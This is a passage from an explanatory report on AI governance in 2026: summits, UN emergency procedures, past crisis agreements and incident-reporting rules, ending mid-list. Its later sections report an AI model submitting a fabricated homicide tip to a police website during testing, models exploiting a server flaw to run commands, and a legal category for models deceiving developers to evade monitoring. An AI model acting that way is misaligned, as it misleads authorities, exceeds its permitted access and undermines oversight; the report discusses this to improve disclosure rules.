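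Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, explained how the two subjects are connected. She said small states often have no chance to share their views on rules that affect them. In her view, a country that cannot understand and regulate an AI system cannot protect its people. When an interviewer asked whether an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, she said yes. She also wanted her government to be able to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, as "a condition of the sale".

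Mottley's "kill switch" is technically simple for a model that a company runs on its own servers. The company could block users in Barbados when the government asked, and the contract could require it to do so within, say, an hour. Getting a company to agree would be harder, because Barbados is a small customer and the company might rather lose it than accept the condition. If all the Caribbean states demanded the same clause, a company that refused would lose more business. The clause would not work for an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. The open models that China recommends would therefore give small states more independence from foreign companies but less ability to stop a dangerous model.

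According to Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's special envoy for digital technologies, high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. If a widely used model caused the same failure in every country at once, most poor countries would have nobody responsible for dealing with it, so spending on skills and equipment is a safety measure for them.

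### Guterres's proposed framework

At the end of the summit Guterres called on UN members to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". He listed six parts:

- safety measures that countries hold in common
- similar methods of testing
- clear standards and protections
- a minimum level of transparency
- evaluation of advanced models by independent bodies, with oversight
- help for countries that need it to put all this into practice

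Gill had described the idea three days earlier as "not a treaty" and not regulation. Each country would use the framework to build its own safety arrangements. Guterres likewise said no single model would suit every country, and asked for comparable evaluations, common terms and shared lessons from serious accidents.

Suppose Sierra Leone wants to use a chatbot to give medical advice in Krio, its most widely spoken language. Under such a framework, its health ministry could start from tests that another government had run and published in a common format. It would need to test only what was specific to its own use, such as whether the model gives correct doses in Krio. If the model failed badly, the ministry would describe the failure in the same terms that other countries use, so those countries could check whether their own systems had the same fault. This would save poorer governments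 a lot of work and doesn't require a new treaty.

The fifth part, oversight, is harder to fit into a non-regulatory framework. If each country oversees developers itself, most countries have no power over a developer in California or Hangzhou. If an international body does it, states must give that body authority or companies must agree to give it access. Guterres wanted the oversight to be independent and credible, but he did not say who would carry it out. The other five parts could go ahead while governments argue about this one.

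Guterres also urged states to develop the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). But he leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for it. A year is also short for the UN. The General Assembly took eleven months to go from creating the Global Dialogue to holding it, and states would have to agree on much more for a framework than for a meeting.

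### Why Bridgetown had no negotiated outcome

UN News reported before the summit that the organisers planned no negotiated outcome and expected calls to action and pledges instead. It gave no reason, but the summit's purpose and timing suggest one. The hosts wanted to open a discussion of the framework, and governments could hardly negotiate conclusions before discussing it. Diplomats would also have had about three weeks to agree a text.

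The American position was another obstacle, because Kratsios had rejected new global governance two months earlier. Any consensus text would have had to leave out the oversight that Guterres wanted. With no text to negotiate, the United States could send a diplomat without having to refuse anything. The hosts accepted a weaker result to get a wider discussion. That was a reasonable choice if governments continue the talks, but if they don't, the summit will have produced no commitments.

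The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips on which most AI systems run, so that every country would have a basic level of computing power. Mottley said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. According to an account summarised in Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*, Finland's minister Lulu Ranne saw this as a success for the Call for Control, which 32 states had signed by then.

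Guterres separately proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. Neither he nor the participants named a sum for these ideas in the published accounts.

Companies and richer governments used the occasion to repeat their own priorities. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, said by video that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but he also wanted it to spread faster, especially in the Global South. AI can spread faster without outrunning safety only if countries can test and manage it as quickly as they adopt it, and on Gill's figures they are a long way from that. Macron's proposal to tie market access to the Paris principles rests on the same idea as Mottley's conditions of sale, but he could hope to bring the European market with him, an advantage Mottley lacked as a buyer with little power.

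### Dumfries House, December

After the year's last meeting, a British one with King Charles III, developers agreed to ten principles called the Dumfries House Principles, after a Scottish country house that belongs to the King's charity. LaCasse described them as pledges that the United Kingdom had secured from the companies, so they are company commitments rather than an agreement between governments.

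The ten principles were the third set of voluntary promises by frontier developers in about ten weeks, after those made in Washington and Paris. Miliband had told the Security Council in September that preventing disaster cannot be left to the companies. If so, ten more principles that the companies may abandon are not enough. The British government might reply that it can get pledges now but not global standards. That is a fair defence as long as it keeps working on the standards.

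### Was any of these an emergency summit?

The G7, the Global Dialogue and the World AI Conference were not emergency summits, because they were scheduled long in advance. The meetings at the White House and Dumfries House don't count either, because each included only companies and representatives of a single country.

The Security Council's meeting is harder to classify, but it was closer to an ordinary meeting than an emergency one. Although France chose an urgent subject, which several speakers described as a threat to humanity, the Council meets throughout the year, and France scheduled this meeting for a week when the leaders were already in town.

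Bridgetown fits the definition better. The hosts called it specially, at about three weeks' notice, because they thought risks were growing faster than countries' ability to manage them. However, much of the discussion concerned computing power, skills and languages, which take governments years to improve, so a summit on those subjects would have been just as useful in the spring.

The Paris meeting has the best claim to being an emergency summit. Macron convened it outside the summit series, and national leaders took part. The signatories adopted a text that day and wrote of "the urgency of achieving tangible and immediate results". They treated a fast-growing danger as urgent. The main argument against counting the meeting is that they were not responding to a particular event and nobody had to act the next morning, but that would matter only if "emergency" meant a disaster already under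 way.

If the Paris meeting was an emergency summit, it shows that a determined host can get willing governments and several major developers to sign in a single day. But neither the United States nor China signed, and the signatories left the hardest decisions, on risk limits and compulsory reporting, to later work with no deadline.

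## How would an emergency summit be called, and how fast could it decide?

One UN procedure lets governments call an emergency meeting within a day, and a single host can bring leaders together in about three weeks. Reaching agreement usually takes longer. In three earlier crises, governments needed two months for a plan of action, five months for a narrow treaty, and more than five years for a broad one.

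### Through the UN General Assembly

The experts who wrote to the UN in March 2026 asked for an ordinary special session. Under the UN's *Rules of Procedure*, the Secretary-General must open one within 15 days of a request from the Security Council or from a majority of UN members (97 of 193). Members get at least 14 days' notice if the Council made the request, and at least ten if a majority of members did. The Assembly can also set a date itself.

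One government would probably start the process. If Kenya asked for a session on AI on 1 March, the Secretary-General would immediately ask every other member whether it agreed, and they would have 30 days to answer. If the last agreement needed arrived on 31 March, the session would have to open by 15 April, 45 days after Kenya's request. If Kenya had lined up 96 supporters beforehand, the session could open in ten days.

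These deadlines matter only once a majority wants to meet. The Assembly held its special session on COVID-19 in December 2020, almost nine months after the World Health Organization (WHO) called the outbreak a pandemic.

An emergency special session is much faster. The Assembly created this procedure in November 1950, during the Korean War, in its "Uniting for Peace" resolution. Any nine of the Security Council's 15 members, or a majority of all UN members, can request a session. The Secretary-General must open it within 24 hours of the request, with at least 12 hours' notice. Under Rule 63 of the *Rules of Procedure*, the Assembly then meets only as a full body and takes up the subject without first sending it to a committee.

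The procedure has two conditions. The resolution, quoted in UN Web TV's *Emergency Special Sessions*, requires an apparent "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression", and the Security Council must have failed to act because its permanent members disagreed. An AI system that shut down power grids in several countries might meet the first condition, but a general fear that AI is developing too fast probably would not. The eleven emergency special sessions up to 2022 all concerned armed conflict, military intervention or occupation.

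The General Assembly's eleventh emergency special session shows how quickly the procedure can work. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 and vetoed a Security Council resolution the next day. On 27 February the Council voted to call the session, a decision no permanent member can veto, and the session opened the next day. The Assembly adopted its resolution on 2 March, by 141 votes to 5. Global Issues' *What is a UN General Assembly emergency special session* (2023) dates the session to six days after the invasion, which matches the Assembly's vote rather than the session's opening.

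A draft passes if two-thirds of the members voting support it, so neither the United States nor China could block one on AI. But the Assembly can only recommend action, and Russia did not withdraw its troops when the Assembly demanded it.

### Through the Security Council, the G20 or a single host

Any member of the Security Council can ask for a meeting, and the Council's president must then call one. Members normally get the agenda three days ahead, but in an emergency the president can send it with the meeting notice, so the Council can meet the same day. No permanent member can veto the meeting itself, because the vote on an agenda is procedural.

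The Council can also impose rules faster than any other body. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it required every state to make financing terrorism a crime. Governments would have needed far longer to ratify a treaty. But all five permanent members wanted that rule, and the United States, one of the five, opposes global rules on AI.

The G20, a group of large economies that includes both the United States and China, has no charter and no written procedure for calling an extraordinary summit. The country holding the yearly presidency would normally propose one. The leaders' summit negotiators, known as sherpas, would then work out a text that every member could accept. In March 2020 Saudi Arabia gave about nine days' notice of a video summit, which took place on March 26, 15 days after WHO had called COVID-19 a pandemic. Other members can also propose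 a summit. In October 2008 President George W. Bush invited G20 leaders to Washington with just over three weeks' notice, although Brazil held the presidency.

A single host, such as Macron in Paris, has the least to arrange.

| Route | Who can start it | Time from request to meeting | How participants decide | Force of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special session of the General Assembly | The Security Council, or 97 UN members | 10 to 15 days | Two-thirds of those voting on important questions, otherwise a simple majority | Recommendation |
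| Emergency special session | Any nine Security Council members, or 97 UN members | Up to 24 hours | As above | Recommendation |
| Security Council meeting | Any Council member | Hours | Nine votes and no veto | Can bind every state |
| Extraordinary G20 summit | Usually the country holding the presidency | About nine days (2020) to just over three weeks (2008) | Consensus | Political promise |
| Invitation by one host | Any government | About three weeks in practice | Each guest signs or declines | Political promise |

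The time it takes to call a meeting is therefore rarely the main obstacle. A government choosing between these routes mostly has to decide whose agreement it needs. The Security Council is the best choice if its five permanent members agree, but it can do very little to make rules if they don't. An emergency special session would give a proposal wide support even if a great power objected. The G20 looks more promising for a text that AI developers' home governments would carry out, but any member can hold up the result.

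### Britain's plan for the G20 in 2027

Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States after a summit in Miami in December 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September that he wanted to act as an "honest broker" and draw up one set of global principles and standards for frontier AI. A few hours earlier, President Trump had told the assembly he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Burnham argued that Britain was well placed to mediate because it is America's closest ally, has deep ties with the EU, and works with China, India and Brazil.

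He gave more detail on 30 November, when he told a parliamentary committee that "humans have to remain in control of this technology". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says he wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
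- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham suggested that the independent experts might work inside the laboratories. That would go well beyond the testing arrangements in the Paris Call. The fourth guardrail could be the hardest for China to accept. Burnham told the committee that developers should concentrate models in the hands of good actors, while China promotes open models.

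Britain's AI Security Institute will publish proposals for international standards before the Miami meeting, so governments will have a draft to discuss almost a year before they have to decide. The Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore said in a written answer of 27 November that the government would share its full priorities only after Miami (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The announcement of the Manchester Compact does not mention a treaty or penalties.

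The timetable is hard to reconcile with Burnham's own warning. He quoted a letter in which the Security Institute said it believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. The institute also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). But G20 leaders won't meet in Manchester until 27 and 28 November 2027, according to *媒体：2027年G20峰会主题将是制定人工智能全球标准* (2026), a summary of an Economist report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. By then both the Geneva summit and the UN's next Global Dialogue will be over. If Burnham believes the letter, he has a good reason to call an extraordinary summit in the spring. The regular summit could then settle any remaining questions.

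Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to chair the G20, who brought governments together to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crash. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of an analysis by Politico, notes the comparison but also lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, divisions within the British government and a very tight schedule. Brown's summit took place in April 2009, less than seven months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, when the participating governments were all facing the same recession. Burnham is asking governments to act before they suffer a comparable loss.

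### How long did agreement take in earlier crises?

A reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government at first told other countries nothing, and Swedish technicians discovered the radiation two days later. In mid-May the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposed an international system for prompt warning. Government experts met in Vienna on 21 July and finished a draft in less than four weeks. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It came into force a month later because it needed the consent of only three states.

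The experts could work so quickly because the IAEA had published guidelines on exchanging this kind of information in January 1985. Governments had shown little interest in making them binding until radioactive dust crossed their borders. The duty was also easy to accept, because a state had to tell its neighbours about an accident that might affect them but did not have to close a reactor, admit inspectors or pay compensation. Governments took much longer to agree on rules for running nuclear power stations safely, and adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994.

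During the 2008 financial crisis, Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September, President Bush announced the Washington summit on 22 October, and the leaders met on 14 and 15 November. They adopted a declaration with 47 planned actions, some due by the end of March 2009. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), published by the British think tank Chatham House, reports that more than $2 trillion in asset value had disappeared worldwide. It attributes the quick response to losses that hit all the major economies at once, a well-understood cause, and existing institutions.

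Here too, officials had done much of the work beforehand. The Financial Stability Forum, a group of regulators and central bankers, had published 67 recommendations for reform in April 2008. The small number of participants also helped, since about twenty leaders can agree on a text faster than nearly two hundred. But the agreement they reached in two months was mainly a list of tasks. The Basel III rules, which require banks to hold more capital against losses, followed in December 2010. One of the leaders' firmest promises was to put up no new trade barriers for a year, but it failed almost immediately. By March 2009 the World Bank had found that 17 of the G20's members had introduced measures restricting trade.

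WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020. Its member states did not start negotiating a pandemic agreement until a special session of the World Health Assembly that opened on 29 November 2021. They missed their May 2024 deadline and adopted the agreement on 20 May 2025.

The death toll should have given these governments a stronger reason to agree than governments had in 1986 or 2008. The official count is more than 7 million deaths, and Wilkinson and colleagues cite estimates of 19.2 to 36.3 million excess deaths. But when negotiations began, most rich countries had vaccines and many poor ones were still waiting for them. Poorer governments wanted a guaranteed share of future vaccines in return for samples of new viruses. Countries with large drug industries worried about the cost and about their companies' patents. The 194 members had no agreed draft to start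 from, and the United States left the talks in January 2025.

Negotiators finished the WHO pandemic agreement only by leaving to an annex the hardest question, the details of a planned vaccine-sharing scheme. Manufacturers that join the scheme would aim to give WHO access to 20% of their vaccines in a pandemic, at least half of that as donations. The agreement cannot open for signature until WHO's members adopt the annex.

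| | Nuclear notification | G20 summit | Pandemic agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | 26 April 1986 | 15 September 2008 | 30 January 2020 |
| Work on the text or summit began | 21 July 1986 | 22 October 2008 | 29 November 2021 |
| Governments adopted it | 26 September 1986 | 15 November 2008 | 20 May 2025 |
| Time from shock to adoption | 5 months | 2 months | Almost 5 years and 4 months |
| Earlier text | IAEA guidelines of 1985 | Regulators' recommendations of April 2008 | No agreed draft |
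| Who negotiated | More than 100 IAEA members | About 20 governments | 194 WHO members |
| Cost of keeping the promise | Low | High, but spread over later decisions | High, and disputed |
| Left for later | Safety standards (1994) | Bank capital rules (2010) | Sharing of virus samples and vaccines |

The number of governments involved doesn't explain the differences in speed well, since the nuclear convention had over 100 potential parties and took only five months. Whether an earlier text existed and how hard the promise was to keep both fit the pattern better. Three cases are too few to separate these causes, but an emergency summit on AI would have a much better chance of agreeing quickly if it considered one modest duty that experts had already drafted.

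### Does it take a crisis?

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rapid progress on global AI rules may become possible only when governments and companies can no longer ignore the consequences of doing nothing. They write that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry through international agreements, and that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights. Other governments want investment and access to the technology. A disaster might change these interests in a way that better-designed summits would not.

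They do not welcome such a crisis or expect every crisis to help. Their conditions for success are harm to all the major powers, a clear account of what happened, existing institutions, and somebody with accepted authority to act. COVID-19 was global and urgent, but governments disputed its origins and blamed each other, and the WHO had no power to enforce anything. The opportunity also passes as attention moves elsewhere.

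*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* also covers the WannaCry attack of May 2017, in which malicious software locked people's files and demanded payment. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. The British government changed how it handled cyber emergencies, but the attack led to few new international arrangements because no international institution was responsible for responding.

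A serious AI incident could easily follow the same course. In November 2026 attackers hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, and Burnham said the speed of the attack suggested that AI tools had enabled it. He ordered an investigation and a review of every department's cyber defences, both national measures. He also put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, but he had promised this two months before the attack.

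Even a larger incident might not meet the conditions. Suppose a malfunctioning AI agent stops bank payments in the United States, China and Europe on the same day. All three would lose money, and central banks already know how to work together, so two of the conditions would hold. But investigators might need records that only the developer has in order to find the cause. If an American company refused to hand them over, Chinese officials could suspect a deliberate attack, and governments would begin by arguing about blame, as they did over COVID-19.

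The argument also has a counterexample in the London conference of 1933, where 66 countries met during the Great Depression to stabilise their currencies and revive trade. Every major economy had suffered badly, but President Franklin Roosevelt rejected the currency plan because he wanted freedom to raise prices at home, and the conference collapsed within weeks. A shared loss is therefore not enough to produce agreement if the most powerful government thinks it can recover better alone.

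Governments can sometimes agree without a sudden disaster. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend preparing "off-the-shelf" treaties, and their example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, an agreement to phase down gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. A draft had existed for years before enough governments supported it, and no single catastrophe produced that support. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* also allows for agreement without a crisis, arguing that governments must either rethink the incentives or wait for a crisis to make the need for rules clearer.

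A crisis is therefore probably not essential, but it helps governments that already have a text and a way to carry it out. That is a reason to start drafting now, whether or not a disaster comes. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that states settle a treaty's scope and main duties in advance, divide the rest into parts that they can choose from to suit the emergency, and rely on existing enforcement bodies. They also want AI safety institutes to have a formal role in responding to a crisis. The standards that Britain's institute is preparing could serve as the text governments need in advance, even if the Manchester summit adopts nothing.

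Preparation also affects fairness. After the 2008 financial crisis, advanced economies wrote most of the new financial rules, and poorer countries hurt by the crisis had little influence over them. A G20 agreement on AI could repeat this, because most UN members would see it only after the bargaining was over. Britain could reduce the problem by sending the drafts to the UN's Global Dialogue in May 2027 for comment.

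### Haste, failure and empty chairs

A fair objection to emergency summits is that haste produces vague texts, because ambiguous wording is the quickest way to settle a dispute. For example, the Paris promise of a common evaluation framework has no deadline.

More time does not guarantee a clearer text. Negotiators spent three and a half years on the pandemic agreement and still postponed its central bargain, while the nuclear convention took five months and contains a definite duty to notify. Governments must report an accident that could be of "radiological safety significance" for another state, but even this convention leaves an important term open, because it gives no figure for how much radiation that means. Haste does the least damage when governments are agreeing to one action and experts have already debated the wording. An emergency summit that tried to cover testing, liability,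 military AI and access to computing power in a weekend would almost certainly produce generalities.

A failed summit can also do harm. Leaders who refuse a proposal in public find it harder to accept later, and companies may conclude that no rule is coming. At the Copenhagen climate conference of December 2009, governments could not adopt a new treaty and only took note of a short accord. They needed another six years to reach the Paris Agreement, though they reused Copenhagen's approach of letting each country set its own target. The London conference of 1933 produced less of lasting use, and countries went on protecting their own currencies and markets.

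The host can lower the risk of a failed summit by having officials settle the text before leaders commit to attending, and by preparing a smaller agreement to fall back on. Delay is also risky if the danger is growing, so the possibility of failure is a better reason to prepare well than to do nothing.

The most serious objection is that the United States or China might stay away, or attend and refuse to sign. In 1986 the country responsible for the accident supported the new rule, and in 2008 the country where the crisis began hosted the summit. Neither is likely to happen with AI unless the American position changes. According to Sputnik, Burnham has admitted that it will not be easy to create controls that both powers accept. His government can offer the Security Institute's expertise as a neutral basis for talks, but good tests may not persuade a government that rejects global oversight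 in principle.

If the United States and China refused, the other governments could go ahead without them, as WHO's members did after the Americans left. This would set common rules for countries that buy and use AI, but it would not oblige the American or Chinese government to reveal what happens inside a laboratory. If those two governments accepted any duty, it would most likely be to report serious incidents, because a government can warn others about an accident without giving inspectors access to model weights. The Soviet Union accepted a similar duty for nuclear accidents while keeping control of its reactors.

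## Which rules on safety disclosure could a summit adopt?

An emergency summit could base its safety disclosure rules on six existing texts: voluntary frameworks from the G7 and the OECD, a European Union code tied to a law, laws in California and New York, and a proposal from an American advocacy group. The best starting point for a quick agreement is a short incident notice that appears almost word for word in both the California and New York laws. However, both states define a serious incident very narrowly. None of the six texts would have obliged Anthropic to report that one of its models sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026.

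### The G7 and OECD frameworks

The OECD opened an online platform in February 2025 where developers report how they follow the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct. They all answer the same questions, including how they identify risks, test models and handle incidents. The answers are public and directly comparable. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic agreed before the launch to file theirs by 15 April, as Hersey reported. Taking part is voluntary, and a developer whose answers lack detail faces no penalty.

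Sara Hooker, then Cohere's vice president of research, welcomed the standard questions but doubted how much voluntary commitments would achieve in the long term. Cohere had written mainly about privacy, security and languages, while other companies concentrated on what she called "more sci fi, long-term risks". If companies all answered the same questions, readers could more easily see such differences. They could also more easily spot tentative phrases such as "we may decide", which Lisa Soder of the research group Interface criticised at the Paris summit.

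The OECD's common framework for reporting AI incidents, also published in February 2025, is a form for describing single events, with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, human rights, property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an AI hazard. Governments that adopt the form still have to decide who must fill it in, how soon, and what happens to those who don't.

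For incident reporting, the OECD's form is more useful to a summit than the Hiroshima questions, which cover a company's general practices. The form also has a place for near misses, which the American laws mostly leave out.

### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents without undue delay. They report to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice, written by independent experts, that turns "undue delay" into days:

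- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights

Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Signing the code is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed and Meta refused, but the duty in the Act applies to all of them. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

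### California and New York

California's law has been in force since January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore fall under the EU's rules but not California's. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

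- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves this term for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

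Under the first definition, if a foreign spy copied the weights of a leading model, the developer would not have to report it until someone was hurt. Legislators could have used the wider definition in the same law's whistleblower protections, which also counts thefts that lead to property damage or loss.

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law's wording for the 24-hour rule is narrower than the "imminent public threat" described in Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. An imminent threat to a bank's computers, for example, would not meet it.

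New York's RAISE Act is now very similar to California's law. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the original bill unless she could replace its whole text with California's. Legislators compromised, accepting most of the Californian text but keeping several provisions of their own. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). IRMI confirms that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

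The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats California's four definitions but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. The reporting period also starts earlier, as soon as a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) called this a "significant reversal", because Hochul had proposed California's 15 days and would have required a report only for a definite incident. The earlier start matters because a company that suspected its model had caused a fatal accident could otherwise investigate for weeks before the reporting period began.

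New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to receive the reports, and the office can add reporting requirements by regulation. Large developers must file a statement naming their main owners and renew it every two years. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day the statement is missing.

In both states, all frontier developers must report incidents, but the civil penalties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train a frontier model, hide a fatal incident and face no fine under either law. A summit that copied these laws should close this gap.

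The two states also require routine safety disclosure. When a developer releases a frontier model, it must publish the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on using it. Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Normally every three months, they must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Since the two states' requirements are nearly identical, a summit could adopt them with little drafting, though summaries are a modest requirement.

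### The American proposal on AI that builds AI

In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a proposal to require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. This would give the federal government a closer view of that work (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). At the time, a federal task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers.

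The proposal covers how much of a developer's research its internal models now do, which the state laws largely miss. A developer can assess the catastrophic risk of those models without disclosing this. If AI research is speeding up because AI does more of it, governments would want to know before the next release. But competitors would want this information too, so companies are likely to resist publishing it.

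The table sets out the six regimes. California's and New York's fines are maximums per violation.

| Regime | Who reports what | To whom | Deadline | What becomes public | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima framework | Developers that volunteer, on their risk practices | The OECD's platform | None for single incidents | The answers | None |
| OECD incident framework | Whoever a government chooses, on AI incidents and hazards | Whichever body a government chooses | Set by each government | Decided by each government | None of its own |
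| EU code of practice | Developers of models with systemic risk, on serious incidents | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Summaries of safety documents where needed to manage systemic risk; no general duty to publish incident reports | 3% of turnover or €15 million under the AI Act |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, on critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Release reports; yearly anonymised totals from 2027 | $1 million, large developers only |
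| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Release reports; yearly anonymised totals from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | AI companies, on their use of AI to develop new models | The federal government | None in force | Nothing yet | None in force |

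### The false tip in Philadelphia

Late on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic sells to businesses and developers, filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a site the Philadelphia Police Department uses to collect tips about real killings. Anthropic had the model "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026).

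ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case." The model added that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description of a perpetrator. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic had instructed the model never to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited it from submitting forms. The tip was marked as spam, and no investigator received it.

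Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the false homicide tip in its test logs on 28 September. The company told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) two days later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

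Anthropic found the tip after 72 days, and the police heard about it nine days later, for a total delay of 81 days. The next table applies each regime to these dates, assuming that Haiku 4.5 was trained with enough computing power to fall under all three laws and that New York's law was already in force.

| Regime | Would it have required a report? | Deadline if the tip had qualified |
|---|---|---|
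| Hiroshima framework | No; developers describe their practices, not each incident | None |
| OECD framework | No; the tip looks like a hazard, but the framework creates no duty | None |
| EU code | No; the tip caused no serious harm of the listed kinds | 13 October, under the 15-day category |
| California | No; nobody was hurt, and the model did not deceive its developer to escape control | 13 October |
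| New York | No, for the same reasons | 1 October |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | No; it is only a proposal | None |

None of these rules therefore required Anthropic to tell the police and the public, but it did. It would have met a 15-day deadline but would have missed New York's by six days. It also told the White House about the cases that involved American government agencies, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

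The EU's research exemption probably would not have covered this case. The AI Act exempts testing of models before they go on the market, but Haiku 4.5 was already on sale, and the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The EU's rules would not apply mainly because the tip did so little damage. If the same thing had happened on a French police site and officers had wrongly detained somebody because of it, Anthropic might well have had 15 days to report a breach of fundamental rights. In California, a wrongful arrest without an injury would still not have required a report.

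Other behaviour in the same Anthropic report is closer to what the European code covers. Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, which could count as a cybersecurity breach that must be reported within five days. Anthropic said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact", so it could argue that the breach was not serious. The authorities need enough detail to test that argument, and at present they get it only if the company chooses to provide it.

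Under the proposal by Americans for Responsible Innovation, officials might have learned that developers were letting models invent their own tasks on random live websites, and could then have asked about safeguards before July. That would have depended on how broadly the final rule defined the use of AI in development. The rule would not have produced a report on the tip itself.

### A definition that includes near misses

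A common text would need a shared definition of a serious incident. The American states and the EU mostly define one by its results, so whether a model's action counts can depend on luck. The Philadelphia tip did no harm because it ended up in spam, but the same fault could have led a detective to spend a month looking for a suspect who didn't exist.

Governments could keep the European list of harms and add one kind of near miss, in which a model acts on a real outside system in a way its developer did not intend and could plausibly have caused one of those harms. The OECD's definition of a hazard already includes the condition of plausible harm. This rule would cover the false tip and the commands run on a server, but not a chatbot's wrong answer about geography.

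Companies could object that they would have to report thousands of trivial events. They have published fewer so far. Anthropic sorted its cases into four categories, and OpenAI had disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour the month before, according to Fortune. But these are only the cases the companies looked for and chose to publish, and the total will rise as more people use AI agents. A sensible compromise would require companies to report actual harm immediately and near misses in monthly batches.

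A wider definition could also discourage companies from looking for problems, because each discovery would create a duty to report. Governments can reduce this risk by punishing companies for hiding incidents rather than for having them.

### A clock, and a duty to look

New York's 72 hours would be a reasonable common deadline, because the first notice can be very short. Both states ask for four things:

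- the date of the incident
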